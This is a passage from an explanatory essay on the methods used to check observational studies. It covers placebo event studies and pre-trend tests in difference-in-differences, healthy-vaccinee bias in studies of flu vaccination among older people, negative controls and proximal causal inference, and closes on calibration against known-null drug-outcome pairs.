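Statisticians have since developed many variants of difference-in-differences. Coglianese and Fang (2026), in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, used fake policies to compare 13 methods on monthly American data from 1990 to 2024. They drew one month at random from each year between 1992 and 2022, and pretended that a policy had started in that month in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, one at a time. Doing this for five economic outcomes gave 7,905 fake events for each version of a method, and more than 134,000 estimated event studies in total.

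An event study estimates the effect separately for each period around an event, here from 12 months before to 12 months after. Because the events are fake, Coglianese and Fang treat every estimate as error. They score each method by its mean squared error, the average of the squared estimates over the months after the event. For unemployment, ordinary difference-in-differences scored 1.56, or a typical error of about 1.25 percentage points. A researcher studying one state could easily find a one-point effect on unemployment when no event had occurred.

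Five of the methods are newer versions of the ordinary regression, designed for policies that states adopt at different times. Because only one state was treated, they reduced to the ordinary regression and gave identical results. Two matching methods use only comparison states that resemble the treated state, here in their share of foreign-born residents. The other five are synthetic control and four related methods. Elastic net synthetic control allows negative weights, and synthetic difference-in-differences weights years as well as states. Generalized synthetic control estimates a few influences common to all states and how strongly the treated state responds to each. Matrix completion treats the counterfactual as missing entries in a table of states and months and estimates them from the observed entries.

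The table gives each method's squared error relative to ordinary difference-in-differences. A negative number means that the method was more accurate.

| | Unemployment | House-price growth | Employment growth (seasonally adjusted) | Employment growth (unadjusted) | Labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity score matching | +12% | −9% | −1% | +9% | +19% |
| Synthetic control | −16% | −60% | +8% | −4% | −10% |
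| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −20% | +25% | +8% | −8% | −11% |
| Matrix completion | −29% | +52% | +27% | −35% | −28% |
| Elastic net synthetic control | +248% | −65% | +78% | −9% | +13% |
| Generalized synthetic control | +95% | +2,278% | +10,662% | +216% | +164% |

No method was best overall. Matrix completion was best for three outcomes but worse than the ordinary method for the other two. Coglianese and Fang attribute the large swings to how some methods are fitted to the months before the event, which helps in some cases and leads to overfitting in others.

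Simpler decisions often mattered as much as the choice of method. Measuring each effect relative to the last month before the event cut the squared error of synthetic control by 69% for one employment series. Using seasonally adjusted data cut squared error by 23% on average across methods. But adding states' background characteristics usually changed squared error by less than 10%.

The event's location mattered at least as much as the method. Errors were smallest for large, varied states such as Pennsylvania, Ohio and Illinois, and largest for Nevada, Hawaii and Alaska. On Coglianese and Fang's scale, Nevada's error was more than 26 times Pennsylvania's. This ratio can exaggerate the difference, because the scale runs from zero for the most accurate state to one for the least accurate. For example, three states with squared errors of 10, 11 and 36 would score 0, 0.04 and 1. The third state's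 score would be 26 times the second's, but its squared error would be only about three times as large.

These differences between states violate exchangeability, which any test that ranks a treated state among placebo states requires. Judging a policy in Nevada against fake policies in Pennsylvania and Ohio would underestimate how large the method's errors can be in Nevada, and would too often find effects that aren't there. Fake policies at other dates in Nevada would be a better comparison.

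### Why random events cannot reveal selection

Bertrand and colleagues set aside bias from the way states choose their laws and study only the standard errors. Coglianese and Fang use random placebo events, so the errors in their estimates average out. They write that the bias is zero by definition because the true effect is zero, but a method can be biased even when the true effect is zero.

In ordinary difference-in-differences, each state's placebo estimate is its own change minus the average change in all the other states. If the outcome rises in only one state, that state's estimate rises and all the others fall. The estimates for any given date therefore sum to exactly zero across the states, however much their trends differ. Differences in trend widen the spread of the placebo estimates but cannot change their average.

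Placebo laws assigned at random can mislead, because real policies are not random. Suppose that minimum wages have no effect on restaurant employment, which is growing one percentage point faster in 25 booming states than in the other 25. If a researcher repeatedly assigns placebo laws to 25 states at random, as Bertrand and colleagues did, she will nearly always get a mixture of the two kinds. Her placebo estimates will average zero, with a typical error of about 0.14 points. But if legislators raise minimum wages when business is good, and the 25 booming states are the ones that act, she will estimate that the real laws have an effect of one point. This is seven times the typical placebo error, so the placebo test would make her very confident of an effect that does not exist.

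To detect this bias, she needs a placebo test that keeps the same states as the treated group. The obvious choice is to estimate the policy's "effect" in the years just before they adopted it. If the booming states were already diverging from the comparison states by then, those estimates should differ from zero.

### Trends before the policy

In an event study of a real policy, the estimates for the years before it began should all be close to zero. Economists usually plot them and look for any that are statistically significant. Finding none makes parallel trends more plausible but does not establish them. According to the documentation for the did package, a widely used program for difference-in-differences, trends may be parallel before a policy and diverge afterwards, or the reverse.

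The test can also miss a trend that is already there. Suppose the economist has data for the two years before the minimum wage went up. From the first year to the second, restaurant employment grew by 0.3 percentage points more in her state than in the neighbouring one, with a standard error of 0.2. The difference is below the 0.39 needed for significance at the 5% level, so her study passes. But if her state would have kept gaining 0.3 points a year on its neighbour, her estimate for the third year after the increase is 0.9 points too high, and a true effect of −1.0 would appear as −0.1.

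Her data do not rule out a yearly difference as large as 0.69 points, the upper end of the 95% interval. A difference that large would bias the third-year estimate by 2.1 points. If the true difference is 0.3 points, a test this imprecise will detect it only 32% of the time.

Roth's *Pre-test with Caution* (2022) examined how common this problem is in published work. Roth found 70 papers with event-study plots in three leading economics journals between 2014 and mid-2018, of which 12 had usable data and met the other criteria. None of the 12 discussed how large a trend its data could rule out. For each one, Roth calculated how steep a straight-line difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a trend was often about as large as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes larger.

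Even with trends that the test would detect only half the time, 95% confidence intervals missed the true average effect 9% of the time in the best of the 12 designs and 76% in the worst, rather than the intended 5%. Roth explains this with a simple case that has two equally precise estimates, one for a year before the policy and one for a year after, both measured against the year in between. A steady trend moves the two estimates the same distance from zero, in opposite directions. If the test detects the trend half the time, the later estimate will also be significant half the time, even if the policy did nothing.

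More years of earlier data help if the trend is steady, but they help less if recent events led to the policy. In Roth's example, a study of Covid-19 cases, trends before 2019 would be of little use. The 12 papers are not a random sample. Journals may prefer studies with flat earlier trends, which imprecise tests are more likely to show.

### What happens when only passing studies survive

Selecting studies that pass the test can make the bias larger. Suppose many economists study policies like this one, and in every case the treated state is really gaining 0.3 points a year. The studies that pass are those in which chance made the earlier trend look flatter. With a standard error of 0.2, their estimates of that trend average about 0.19, but the real trend is 0.3.

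The same luck can also inflate the later estimates, because an event study measures every year against the last one before the policy. Suppose that by chance the treated state's figure for that reference year is too low. The rise up to that year then looks smaller, so the study is more likely to pass. But the rise after it looks larger, which adds to the bias. Roth's general formula is:

bias after passing = original bias + link × shift

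The shift is how far selection moves the average earlier estimate, and the link is how strongly the later estimate moves with the earlier ones. In the example, with independent and equally noisy yearly figures, the link is one half and the shift is about 0.11. Selection therefore adds about 0.05 to the bias in each later year. The bias rises from 0.30 to 0.35 in the first year and from 0.90 to 0.95 in the third.

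Roth proves that selection always makes the bias worse if the gap between the groups keeps moving in one direction and the estimates are equally noisy and equally correlated. The first condition fails in some settings, such as job training, where people often enrol after a drop in their earnings and might have recovered without the training.

With trends that the test would detect half the time, selection increased the bias in the average effect in ten of the 12 published designs and reduced it in two. The median increase was about 12% and the largest was 48%. In one design, selection more than doubled the bias in the first-year effect.

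These calculations assume that every study has the same trend. In practice, some studies have parallel trends and others do not, and the test removes more of the flawed ones, those without parallel trends. Roth's model of publication includes both this screening and the bias that selection adds to the flawed studies that pass. If half of all studies have parallel trends and the other half have trends that differ by 0.3 points a year, about 95% of the sound studies and 68% of the flawed ones pass, so the flawed share falls from 50% to 42%. Average bias across all studies falls from 0.45 to 0.40 in the third year, but only from 0.150 to 0.147 in the first, where selection adds proportionally more bias. If 90% of studies were flawed, screening would increase the average first-year bias from 0.27 to about 0.31.

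Selecting on the result of a pre-trends test does little harm when trends are parallel. In that case, a test that treats upward and downward trends alike leaves the later estimates unbiased. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2026), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, cite a proof by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille that confidence intervals also remain valid after a wide class of such tests, though they may be wider than necessary. But researchers run the test because they do not know whether trends are parallel, so they cannot assume these guarantees apply.

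### A simulation in which passing helped

Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, simulated studies in which the treatment had no effect but the treated group drifted away from the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations per period. Of all the simulated studies, 72% found a significant effect. Among those that passed a joint test of pre-treatment trends, 25% did, which is still five times the nominal 5% rate.

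This seems to contradict Roth, who found that passing the test usually made the bias worse. Ghose Chowdhury counts significant results, whereas Roth mainly measures the average size of the bias, and an imprecise study can have a large bias without producing a significant result. But this difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Roth also calculated how often confidence intervals miss the true effect. With trends that the test would detect half the time, passing raised that rate in nine of the 12 designs and lowered it in two.

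The mix of studies could account for much of the drop. Suppose that half of a set of studies are large and half are small, and that all have the same drift:

| | Found a false effect | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Large studies | 100% | 1% |
| Small studies | 20% | 90% |
| All studies | 60% | 45.5% |

Nearly all the studies that pass are small, so only about 21% of them report a false effect, compared with 60% of the full set. Passing has not made any study more reliable. The bias is the same in all of them, but the small ones are too noisy for it to show up as significant. If Ghose Chowdhury's percentages pool studies of different sizes, as in this example, the fall from 72% to 25% overstates how much passing the test protects a researcher in her own study.

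Passing can also reduce the bias itself if the link in Roth's formula is negative. This may happen when a single estimate compares all the years after the policy with all the years before it, so that no one reference year matters much. Suppose the treated state's outcome was trending upward, but chance shocks lowered it just before the policy and made the trend look flat. If such shocks tend to persist, they will also lower the outcome after the policy and offset part of the bias. Ghose Chowdhury's simulations include estimates of this kind and persistent errors, but the two percentages do not show how much this offset contributed.

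The simulation and Roth's analysis lead to similar advice for readers of a single study. Passing the test does not bring the false-positive rate down to 5% if the trends really differ, and readers can conclude little from a pass unless the researcher also reports how large a difference the test could have detected.

### Bounds that scale with the earlier trend

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, drop the requirement that trends be parallel and limit how far they can diverge. One version of their approach uses the largest divergence before the policy as a yardstick:

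yearly divergence after the policy ≤ multiplier × largest yearly divergence before it

Suppose the economist estimates an effect of −1.2 in the third year, and the largest divergence before the policy was 0.3 points in a year. With a multiplier of 1, the bias could reach 0.9 by the third year, so the true effect would lie between −2.1 and −0.3, before any allowance for sampling error. With a multiplier of about 1.33 or more, the range would include zero. She can report that figure and let readers judge whether trends might have diverged a third faster after the policy than they ever did before.

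The documentation for moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis* recommends a multiplier of 1 as a benchmark if disturbances after the policy are likely to be about as large as those before it. A researcher who instead expects a smooth drift can limit how much its slope may change from year to year, an approach similar to Spruk's for California's cigarette sales.

The final intervals also allow for uncertainty about the earlier divergence, so noisy data make the conclusion less certain. In the ordinary test, noise makes a pass more likely. But choosing the multiplier takes judgement, and two or three earlier years of data may not include a large disturbance.

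### When a pass permits extrapolation

Rambachan and Roth's bounds apply however badly the earlier trends diverged, so a researcher who uses them doesn't need a pass-or-fail test of those trends. Mikhaeil and Harshaw keep the test and justify it with what they call the conditional extrapolation assumption. The researcher chooses the largest earlier divergence she would tolerate. If the true earlier divergence is below that threshold, she assumes that the later divergence is no worse than the earlier one. If it is above the threshold, she assumes nothing about the later divergence and reports no estimate.

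If the study passes, she reports a range around her estimate:

estimate ± (factor × earlier divergence + allowance for sampling error)

The factor grows with the number of years after the policy, because yearly divergences accumulate. If she measures severity by the worst year, the factor for the average effect over three years is 2. With an earlier divergence of 0.3, the possible biases in the three years are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which average 0.6. Mikhaeil and Harshaw prove that, in large samples, a 95% range of this kind contains the true effect at least 95% of the time among studies that pass the test. The proof requires the true earlier divergence to be clearly below the threshold, because near the threshold a study can either pass or fail.

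They tried the method on Vietnam, where the government abolished elected district councils in some provinces in 2009. They set the threshold at half the size of each outcome. Educational and cultural programmes and tap water use both passed the test, and the ranges for both estimated effects included zero. The number of agricultural extension centres failed because the provinces had diverged too much, so the method gave no estimate for it.

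Whether the test passes can depend on choices that the data do not settle. Mikhaeil and Harshaw compared crime in Virginia, which passed a law on carrying guns in 1989, with crime in neighbouring Maryland, using real state averages and simulated county figures. For assaults, the test passed when they averaged the year-to-year divergences and set the threshold at a fifth of the average assault rate. It failed when they used the largest gap relative to 1988 and set the threshold at half the average rate.

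The extrapolation assumption is as untestable as parallel trends, because both concern what would have happened after the policy. In Mikhaeil and Harshaw's simulations, the ranges worked when the true earlier divergence was below the threshold. When it was slightly above it, some studies still passed by chance. In that case, the divergence after treatment was ten times the earlier one, and the ranges missed the true effect far too often.

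### Earlier trends as a reference distribution

*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (de Chaisemartin, July 2026) proposes comparing the policy year with all the years before it when a long series of earlier data is available. For each year, the researcher calculates the absolute difference between the treated state's change and the untreated state's. If the policy year's difference is among the largest 5%, she concludes that the policy had an effect. Repeating the test for each candidate effect gives the range of plausible effects, as in Liu and Xu's analysis of California.

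This is a placebo test in time that treats each earlier year as a fake policy year. It does not require parallel trends. A state that gains about 0.3 points on its neighbour every year need not create a false effect, because the policy year's gain will look like the others. The differences may even change direction, but their typical size and how often extreme ones occur must stay the same over time. A recession that made all state economies more volatile in the policy year would break this assumption.

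The method's error rate approaches 5% only as the number of years grows. Suppose there are 20 yearly differences, including the policy year's, all equally likely to be the largest. Under the rule as de Chaisemartin states it, a researcher would find an effect if the policy year ranked first or second, which would happen by chance 10% of the time. With 100 differences, the rate would be 6%. Few state policies have 100 years of comparable data, although monthly or quarterly data can supply more differences if the method's assumptions also hold for them.

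The procedure also covers only the first period after the policy, so it does not show how much a small yearly divergence would add up to by the third year, which was the economist's original problem. Like the other two approaches, it uses the disturbances before a policy to estimate those after it, so a one-off event such as the factory closure could still be mistaken for an effect of the policy.

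## Flu vaccination and deaths among older people

Every year has a period without flu, when the vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths. If vaccinated people still die less often than unvaccinated people in those months, something other than the vaccine must explain the difference. Epidemiologists can therefore check their estimates within the same year, whereas economists who check a policy estimate against earlier years must assume that those years resemble the later ones.

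For decades, most of the evidence that the flu vaccine saves older people's lives came from cohort studies, which follow vaccinated and unvaccinated people and compare how many die. An American advisory committee had recommended the vaccine for older people in 1964, presuming that it protected them as well as it protected the young, and after that a placebo-controlled trial seemed unethical. Fedson and colleagues used health records from Manitoba, Canada, to estimate that vaccination cut deaths from all causes by 27 to 30%, and a 2002 meta-analysis of four studies put the reduction at 50% (both cited in Hottes, Skowronski and colleagues, 2011, *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*).

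Simonsen, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Mortality benefits of influenza vaccination in elderly people*, cite estimates that flu causes about 5% of winter deaths among older people, so even a perfect vaccine could not prevent 50% of those deaths. Vaccination among older people had also risen from under 15% to over 65% in four decades, without the fall in flu deaths that such strong protection would imply.

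Many of the cohort researchers had run a falsification test by repeating the comparison in summer. They found much less apparent protection then, and took this as a sign that their winter estimates were reliable.

### The months before the flu arrives

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, studied the months before and after the flu season. They followed 72,527 members of an American health plan aged 65 or over for eight years. For each period they calculated the relative risk, which is the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people, with a 95% confidence interval.

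| | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Taken at face value, the vaccine prevented 61% of deaths before flu season and 44% during it. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated. The bias before the season was large enough to account for the entire apparent benefit during it.

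The steady rise in the relative risks also suggests why the summer test had shown so little sign of bias. People who are dying in October often do not get a flu shot, and many of them are dead by spring. The remaining unvaccinated people are healthier, so most of the bias has gone by summer.

A rough calculation suggests that bias could account for nearly all of the vaccine's apparent benefit. If the bias faded evenly from 0.39 to 0.74, it would have been about 0.565 halfway through, close to the relative risk of death of 0.56 observed during the flu season. For hospital admissions, the halfway point is 0.835 and the observed figure was 0.82. The bias may not have faded evenly, and the calculation is too crude to detect a real reduction of two or three per cent, but a reduction of 50% would be visible.

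Campitelli and colleagues (2010), in *Influenza vaccination and all-cause mortality in community-dwelling elderly in Ontario, Canada*, found the same pattern among 25,922 health survey respondents. After full adjustment, the ratio of death rates was 0.55 before the flu season, 0.61 during it and 0.74 after it.

### Why adjustment made the bias worse

Researchers normally adjust for differences in health. When Jackson and colleagues adjusted for the diagnosis codes that doctors enter after each visit, the estimates in every period moved further from 1, the value for no effect, so the apparent protection before the flu season got stronger.

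Two factors biased the estimates in opposite directions. People with heart or lung disease have more reason to get vaccinated and are also more likely to die, which makes the vaccine look worse than it is. Frail people, who may be too weak to leave the house, are less likely to get vaccinated, which makes the vaccine look better. Diagnosis codes record heart disease fairly well, but they don't record that someone can no longer wash or dress without help.

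Suppose the vaccine does nothing, but confounding by chronic disease multiplies the relative risk of death by 1.2 and confounding by frailty multiplies it by 0.6. The unadjusted relative risk is then 0.72. Adjusting for chronic disease alone removes the 1.2 and leaves 0.6, a larger false benefit. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* (Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder, 2015) found signs of this in a review of 23 studies. Adjustment strengthened the apparent protection against death by 12% on average, and nine of the studies still showed a significant "effect" of the vaccine outside the flu season.

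Hottes and colleagues studied about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, where Fedson had worked, in each of six seasons from 2000 to 2006. For hospital admissions, they compared people who later got the vaccine with those who did not, using five weeks in September and early October before the annual vaccination campaign began. They could not do this for deaths, because anyone who died in September could not get vaccinated in October, so they used the weeks between the campaign and the arrival of the flu instead. The table gives the percentage by which vaccination appeared to reduce the odds of each outcome.

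| | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission, before the vaccine was available | 26% | 54% |
| Hospital admission, flu season | −9% | 5% |
| Death, after vaccination but before the flu | 42% | 62% |
| Death, flu season | 13% | 31% |
| Death, summer | 4% | 19% |

The adjusted analysis implied that the vaccine prevented half of all hospital admissions for respiratory illness before anyone had received it. Adjusting for age, income, earlier vaccinations, doctor's visits and 30 kinds of illness doubled the error, and matching people on their estimated probability of vaccination did little better. The unadjusted summer estimate of 4% is close enough to zero to pass a placebo test, but the same method was off by 42 percentage points a few months earlier.

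People's vaccination histories help to explain the bias. Before the flu arrived, the odds of dying were 2.45 times as high among people who had skipped the vaccine after getting it in both of the previous two years as among people who had gone without it in all three. Hottes and colleagues suspect that many of those who skipped it had recently become too ill to go and get it. People who got the vaccine after two years without it would have shifted the bias in the opposite direction. They were more likely to go into hospital than the consistently unvaccinated, perhaps because a new illness had prompted them to get the vaccine. But adjusting for vaccination history did not remove the bias either.

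The Manitoba estimates also failed two other tests, which Simonsen and colleagues had proposed. A vaccine should be less effective in years when it is a poor match for the circulating virus, but the estimates showed no clear relation to the match. It should also reduce admissions for flu and pneumonia more than it reduces deaths from all causes, most of which have nothing to do with flu, but the estimated reduction was larger for deaths.

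### Measuring frailty from medical records

Diagnosis codes miss frailty, so Jackson, Nelson and colleagues (2008) turned to medical records in *Influenza vaccination and risk of community-acquired pneumonia in immunocompetent elderly people*. They compared each of 1,173 people in the same health plan who had caught pneumonia outside hospital with two people of the same age and sex who had not. From the records, they noted who smoked, how severe any heart or lung disease was, and signs of frailty.

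MDedge's *Flu Shot May Not Prevent Pneumonia in Elderly* reports that vaccinated people appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season, but that this difference nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for frailty and illness. With the same adjustment, the odds ratio during the flu season was 0.92 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.10), so the vaccine might have prevented nearly a quarter of pneumonia cases or none.

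The researchers used the placebo period to find an adjustment that worked, which is more useful than only reporting a failure, but it makes the second result a weaker test. If an analyst chooses adjustments because they bring the autumn figure to zero, that zero is no longer independent evidence. Similarly, a synthetic control's close fit to the years used to choose its weights is only weak evidence for it. MDedge also reports that the odds ratio for the flu season was 1.04 before the adjustment, so the bias that made the vaccine look 40% protective in autumn did not carry over unchanged into winter.

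Some researchers doubted that frailty explained so much. *Quantifying the potential role of unmeasured confounders* (2008) added functional health, or how well people coped with daily life, to one database analysis and found that the link between vaccination and mortality did not change. But a measure of functional health may miss a decline that began only weeks before the vaccination campaign, as the Manitoba histories suggest happened.

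Another large cohort study, described in the magazine Patient Care, also found 48% lower odds of death among vaccinated people. When its researchers adjusted for a hypothetical unmeasured confounder, the reduction in deaths was still 33%. That is more than six times the share of winter deaths that flu causes, so the confounder they assumed was probably too weak.

### What the vaccine may still do

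These failures show that the cohort estimates have a large bias, but they don't prove that vaccination is useless. Estimates this biased provide little information about the vaccine's true effect in either direction.

Three randomised trials of the standard vaccine in older people offer better evidence, though not about deaths. Hottes and colleagues report that vaccination reduced flu illness by 58% in a Dutch trial and 65% in a trial in Bangkok. A Russian trial in nursing homes found a 50% reduction, but its confidence interval included zero. The trials mostly enrolled the younger and healthier members of this age group. They also identified flu from antibodies in the blood, which may exaggerate how well a vaccine works.

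If the vaccine prevented 58% of flu deaths too, and flu causes 5% of winter deaths, it would reduce winter deaths by about 3%, a relative risk of 0.97. That would save many lives in a country with millions of older people, but a cohort study with a bias as large as the one in the health plan could not detect an effect this small.

Michael Jackson, who led the pneumonia study, drew the same distinction. In CIDRAP's *Study: Flu shots may not protect elderly from pneumonia* (2008), he said he would still want his grandmother to get the vaccine, because it is safe and even a slight reduction in risk would be worthwhile. Remschmidt and colleagues advise researchers to stop using cohort studies of administrative records to measure the vaccine's effect on broad outcomes such as death from any cause.

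### What makes a negative control valid

Deaths before the flu season are a negative control outcome. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the name among epidemiologists in 2010, but the idea is older than the name. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) formally sets out the conditions for using negative controls.

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In the flu example, underlying health is an unmeasured confounder with arrows to vaccination, to deaths during the flu season and to deaths before the season. Another arrow, from vaccination to deaths during the season, represents the effect that researchers want to measure. No arrow runs from vaccination to deaths before the season, so if those two are associated, the association must come from underlying health.

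A negative control can also be an exposure that should not directly affect the outcome. *An Introduction to Negative Control and Proximal Causal Learning* (Shi, 2022) gives the example of whether stress during pregnancy affects birth weight. The father's stress does not directly affect the baby, but family circumstances affect both parents. If the father's stress predicts birth weight among mothers who were equally stressed, family circumstances are probably distorting the estimated effect of the mother's stress too. The comparison has to hold the mother's stress constant, just as the test with Russian sports channels had to hold the news signal constant.

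Write A for the real exposure, Y for the real outcome, Z for the negative control exposure, W for the negative control outcome and U for the unmeasured confounders. Y(a) is the outcome a person would have had if A had been set to a, and the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The conditions, among people who are alike in every measured characteristic, are:

negative control outcome: W(a, z) = W, and W ⊥ (A, Z) given U

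negative control exposure: Y(a, z) = Y(a), and Z ⊥ Y(a) given U

The first half of each line rules out a causal effect. Changing either exposure would not change W, and changing Z while holding A fixed would not change Y. The second half requires that no other association remains among people with the same value of U.

A coin toss satisfies all of these conditions, because vaccination does not affect how a coin lands and the coin is independent of everything else. But it would pass every test, however biased the study. The confounders of the real exposure and outcome must therefore also influence the control. No statistical test can confirm that they do, because nobody has measured them, so the researcher has to argue for it from knowledge of the subject. *Negative controls and how to use them* cites a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which gave a reason for assuming that the control shared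 the bias. Some drug-safety researchers instead use dozens of controls at once and do not argue for each.

### Controls that pass or fail for the wrong reason

Suppose that the vaccine does nothing, and that 5% of vaccinated people are frail compared with 15% of unvaccinated people. The researcher does not know who is frail. She compares winter deaths and tries two negative control outcomes:

| | Risk if frail | Risk if not frail | Relative risk, vaccinated to unvaccinated |
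|---|---|---|---|
| Death in winter | 20% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Hospital admission for injury | 3% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Insect sting | 1% | 1% | 1.00 |

The useless vaccine appears to halve deaths. Insect stings do not reveal this bias, because frailty does not affect them. The injury estimate of 0.85 does show some bias, but a reader who took it as the size of the bias in the mortality estimate would greatly underestimate the problem. The study might even pass the check, since with 100 injuries in each group the 95% interval would run from about 0.64 to 1.12, which includes 1. *Negative controls* warns about this case, in which a slight bias in the control accompanies a large one in the main estimate. Shi mentions that Jackson and colleagues also considered using hospital admissions for injury to detect confounding in their 2006 study.

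A negative control can also fail when the study is sound. Suppose instead that frailty is equally common in both groups, so there is no confounding, and that the vaccine works. Flu makes some people weak enough to fall. If 5% of injuries happen this way and the vaccine prevents half of them, the relative risk for injuries is 0.975. With about 15,000 injuries in each group, that difference would be statistically significant. A researcher who assumed that vaccines cannot affect injuries would then reject a good estimate.

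Deaths before the flu season would have the same fault if some flu were already circulating. Flu reached Manitoba so early in the winter of 2003–04 that Hottes and colleagues could not define a pre-season period, so they left that year out of the comparison. Early flu could explain a relative risk slightly below 1, but not one of 0.39, because the vaccine would have to prevent 61% of all deaths when flu was causing hardly any.

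Negative controls are also poor at detecting errors that push an estimate towards zero. If a clinic's records are wrong about who got the vaccine, the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups will look more alike on every outcome, and the check will pass. *Negative controls and how to use them* suggests a positive control for such cases.

### Using a pair of controls to remove the bias

Subtracting a control's bias from the main estimate, as with the college graduates in the minimum-wage studies, works only if the two biases are equal. Difference-in-differences makes the same assumption, using the outcome before the policy as the negative control. Equal bias is implausible for injuries and deaths, and the 2008 pneumonia study suggests that bias can differ between autumn and winter even for the same outcome.

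Proximal causal inference drops the assumption of equal bias and uses two controls, one an outcome and one an exposure. Shi explains the simplest version by writing each bias as a product:

bias in deaths = link between vaccination and frailty × effect of frailty on deaths

gap in injuries = link between vaccination and frailty × effect of frailty on injuries

The gap in injuries is therefore the bias in deaths on the wrong scale. To convert it, the researcher needs to know how much more strongly frailty affects deaths than injuries, and she cannot see frailty. A negative control exposure provides the answer. Suppose that people who had a routine eye test last year are less frail, and that the eye test itself affects neither deaths nor injuries. Any gap in deaths between people who did and did not have the test comes from frailty, and so does any gap in injuries. The ratio of the two gaps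 is the conversion factor:

effect = vaccine gap in deaths − vaccine gap in injuries × (eye-test gap in deaths ÷ eye-test gap in injuries)

Here are some invented figures per 1,000 people, with injuries counted before the flu season:

| | Deaths in winter | Injuries in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Neither vaccine nor eye test | 26 | 12 |
| Eye test only | 22 | 10 |
| Vaccine only | 13 | 6 |
| Both | 9 | 4 |

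Vaccinated people have 13 fewer deaths and 6 fewer injuries than unvaccinated people with the same eye-test status. People who had an eye test have 4 fewer deaths and 2 fewer injuries than others with the same vaccination status. Frailty therefore affects deaths twice as strongly as injuries, and the bias in deaths is 2 × (−6), or −12:

effect = −13 − (−6) × (−4 ÷ −2) = −1

The vaccine prevents one death per 1,000, although it seemed to prevent 13. Subtracting the injury gap without converting it would have given 7.

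In practice, researchers do this with two regressions. They first predict injuries from vaccination and eye tests, then regress deaths on vaccination and the predicted injuries. They use predicted injuries because whether a particular person falls is mostly luck, so adjusting for actual injuries would remove only part of the bias. When the relationships are not linear, they look for a bridge function, a formula in vaccination and injuries whose average matches the average number of deaths in every group. In this example the formula is 2 + 2 × injuries, minus 1 for vaccinated people, and it reproduces all four rows.

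The method requires more assumptions than a test does. A test can still work with a control that shares only part of the bias, but in this linear version of the method, the unmeasured confounding must affect deaths and injuries in a fixed proportion. If loneliness also kept people from getting vaccinated, and raised deaths but not injuries, the bias from loneliness would stay in the estimate. Frailty must also add the same number of deaths among vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

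Small violations can change the estimate substantially. Suppose eye tests do save one life per 1,000 by preventing winter accidents. The eye-test gap in deaths becomes −5, the conversion factor rises to 2.5, and the estimated effect of the vaccine becomes −13 + 15, so a vaccine that saves lives appears to cause two extra deaths per 1,000.

The eye test also has to be a reasonably good sign of frailty. If it were a weak one, with gaps of only −0.8 in deaths and −0.4 in injuries, the conversion factor would still be 2. But a chance error that turned −0.4 into −0.2 would double the factor to 4, and the estimate would become 11 extra deaths. Errors in measuring either exposure also make the estimate less reliable. *Negative controls* argues that it may sometimes be better to report a range of possible effects under weaker assumptions than a single corrected number.

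Shi applied the method to a dispute about right heart catheters, tubes that doctors thread into the heart to measure pressure and blood flow. In a study of 5,735 intensive-care patients, those who had a catheter tended to die sooner, but doctors may have used catheters on sicker patients. With conventional adjustment, the estimated loss of survival was 1.29 days (95% interval 0.75 to 1.83). When Shi used the acidity and sodium content of patients' blood as the pair of controls, the estimated loss fell to 0.44 days, with an interval from a loss of 1.00 to a gain of 0.11.

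Swapping the roles of the two blood measurements gave 0.40 days, which Shi takes as verification that the causal diagram is right. The agreement is encouraging, but the swap would not reveal a fault that affected both measurements alike. An algorithm had picked the two measurements from ten candidates by searching for the statistical pattern that valid controls should produce, and the average over all the pairs it found was a loss of 0.71 days. The blood samples also came from the first 24 hours of intensive care, so the correction relies on the assumption that neither the catheter nor any treatment it prompted had changed the patients' blood by then.

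Vaccine researchers have also begun to use paired controls. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* adapts them to test-negative studies, which recruit only patients who seek a test for an infection and compare vaccination between those who test positive and those who test negative. This design removes some of the difference between people who go to the doctor and people who don't, and the paired controls are meant to deal with the remaining confounding.

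## Drug-safety studies calibrated on many known nulls

An epidemiologist who relies on one or two negative controls has to argue that they share the bias she is worried about. Researchers in Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), a network that runs the same analysis code on medical databases in several countries, doubt that anyone can argue this convincingly. In *Method Validity*, a chapter of the network's handbook, Schuemie writes that the true pattern of confounding is unknowable and that a control with exactly the same pattern is unlikely to exist. The network's researchers therefore run their study design on 50 to 100 drug-outcome pairs that they believe have no causal link. The true relative risk for each pair is 1, so the spread of the estimates shows how far off the design's results can be.

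Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tried this on replications of three published analyses. One was a cohort study of whether isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, causes acute liver injury. The other two were studies of whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The case-control study compared recent use of the drug in people with and without bleeding, and the self-controlled study compared each patient's rate of bleeding on and off the drug. All three replications found a highly significant effect, as the originals had.

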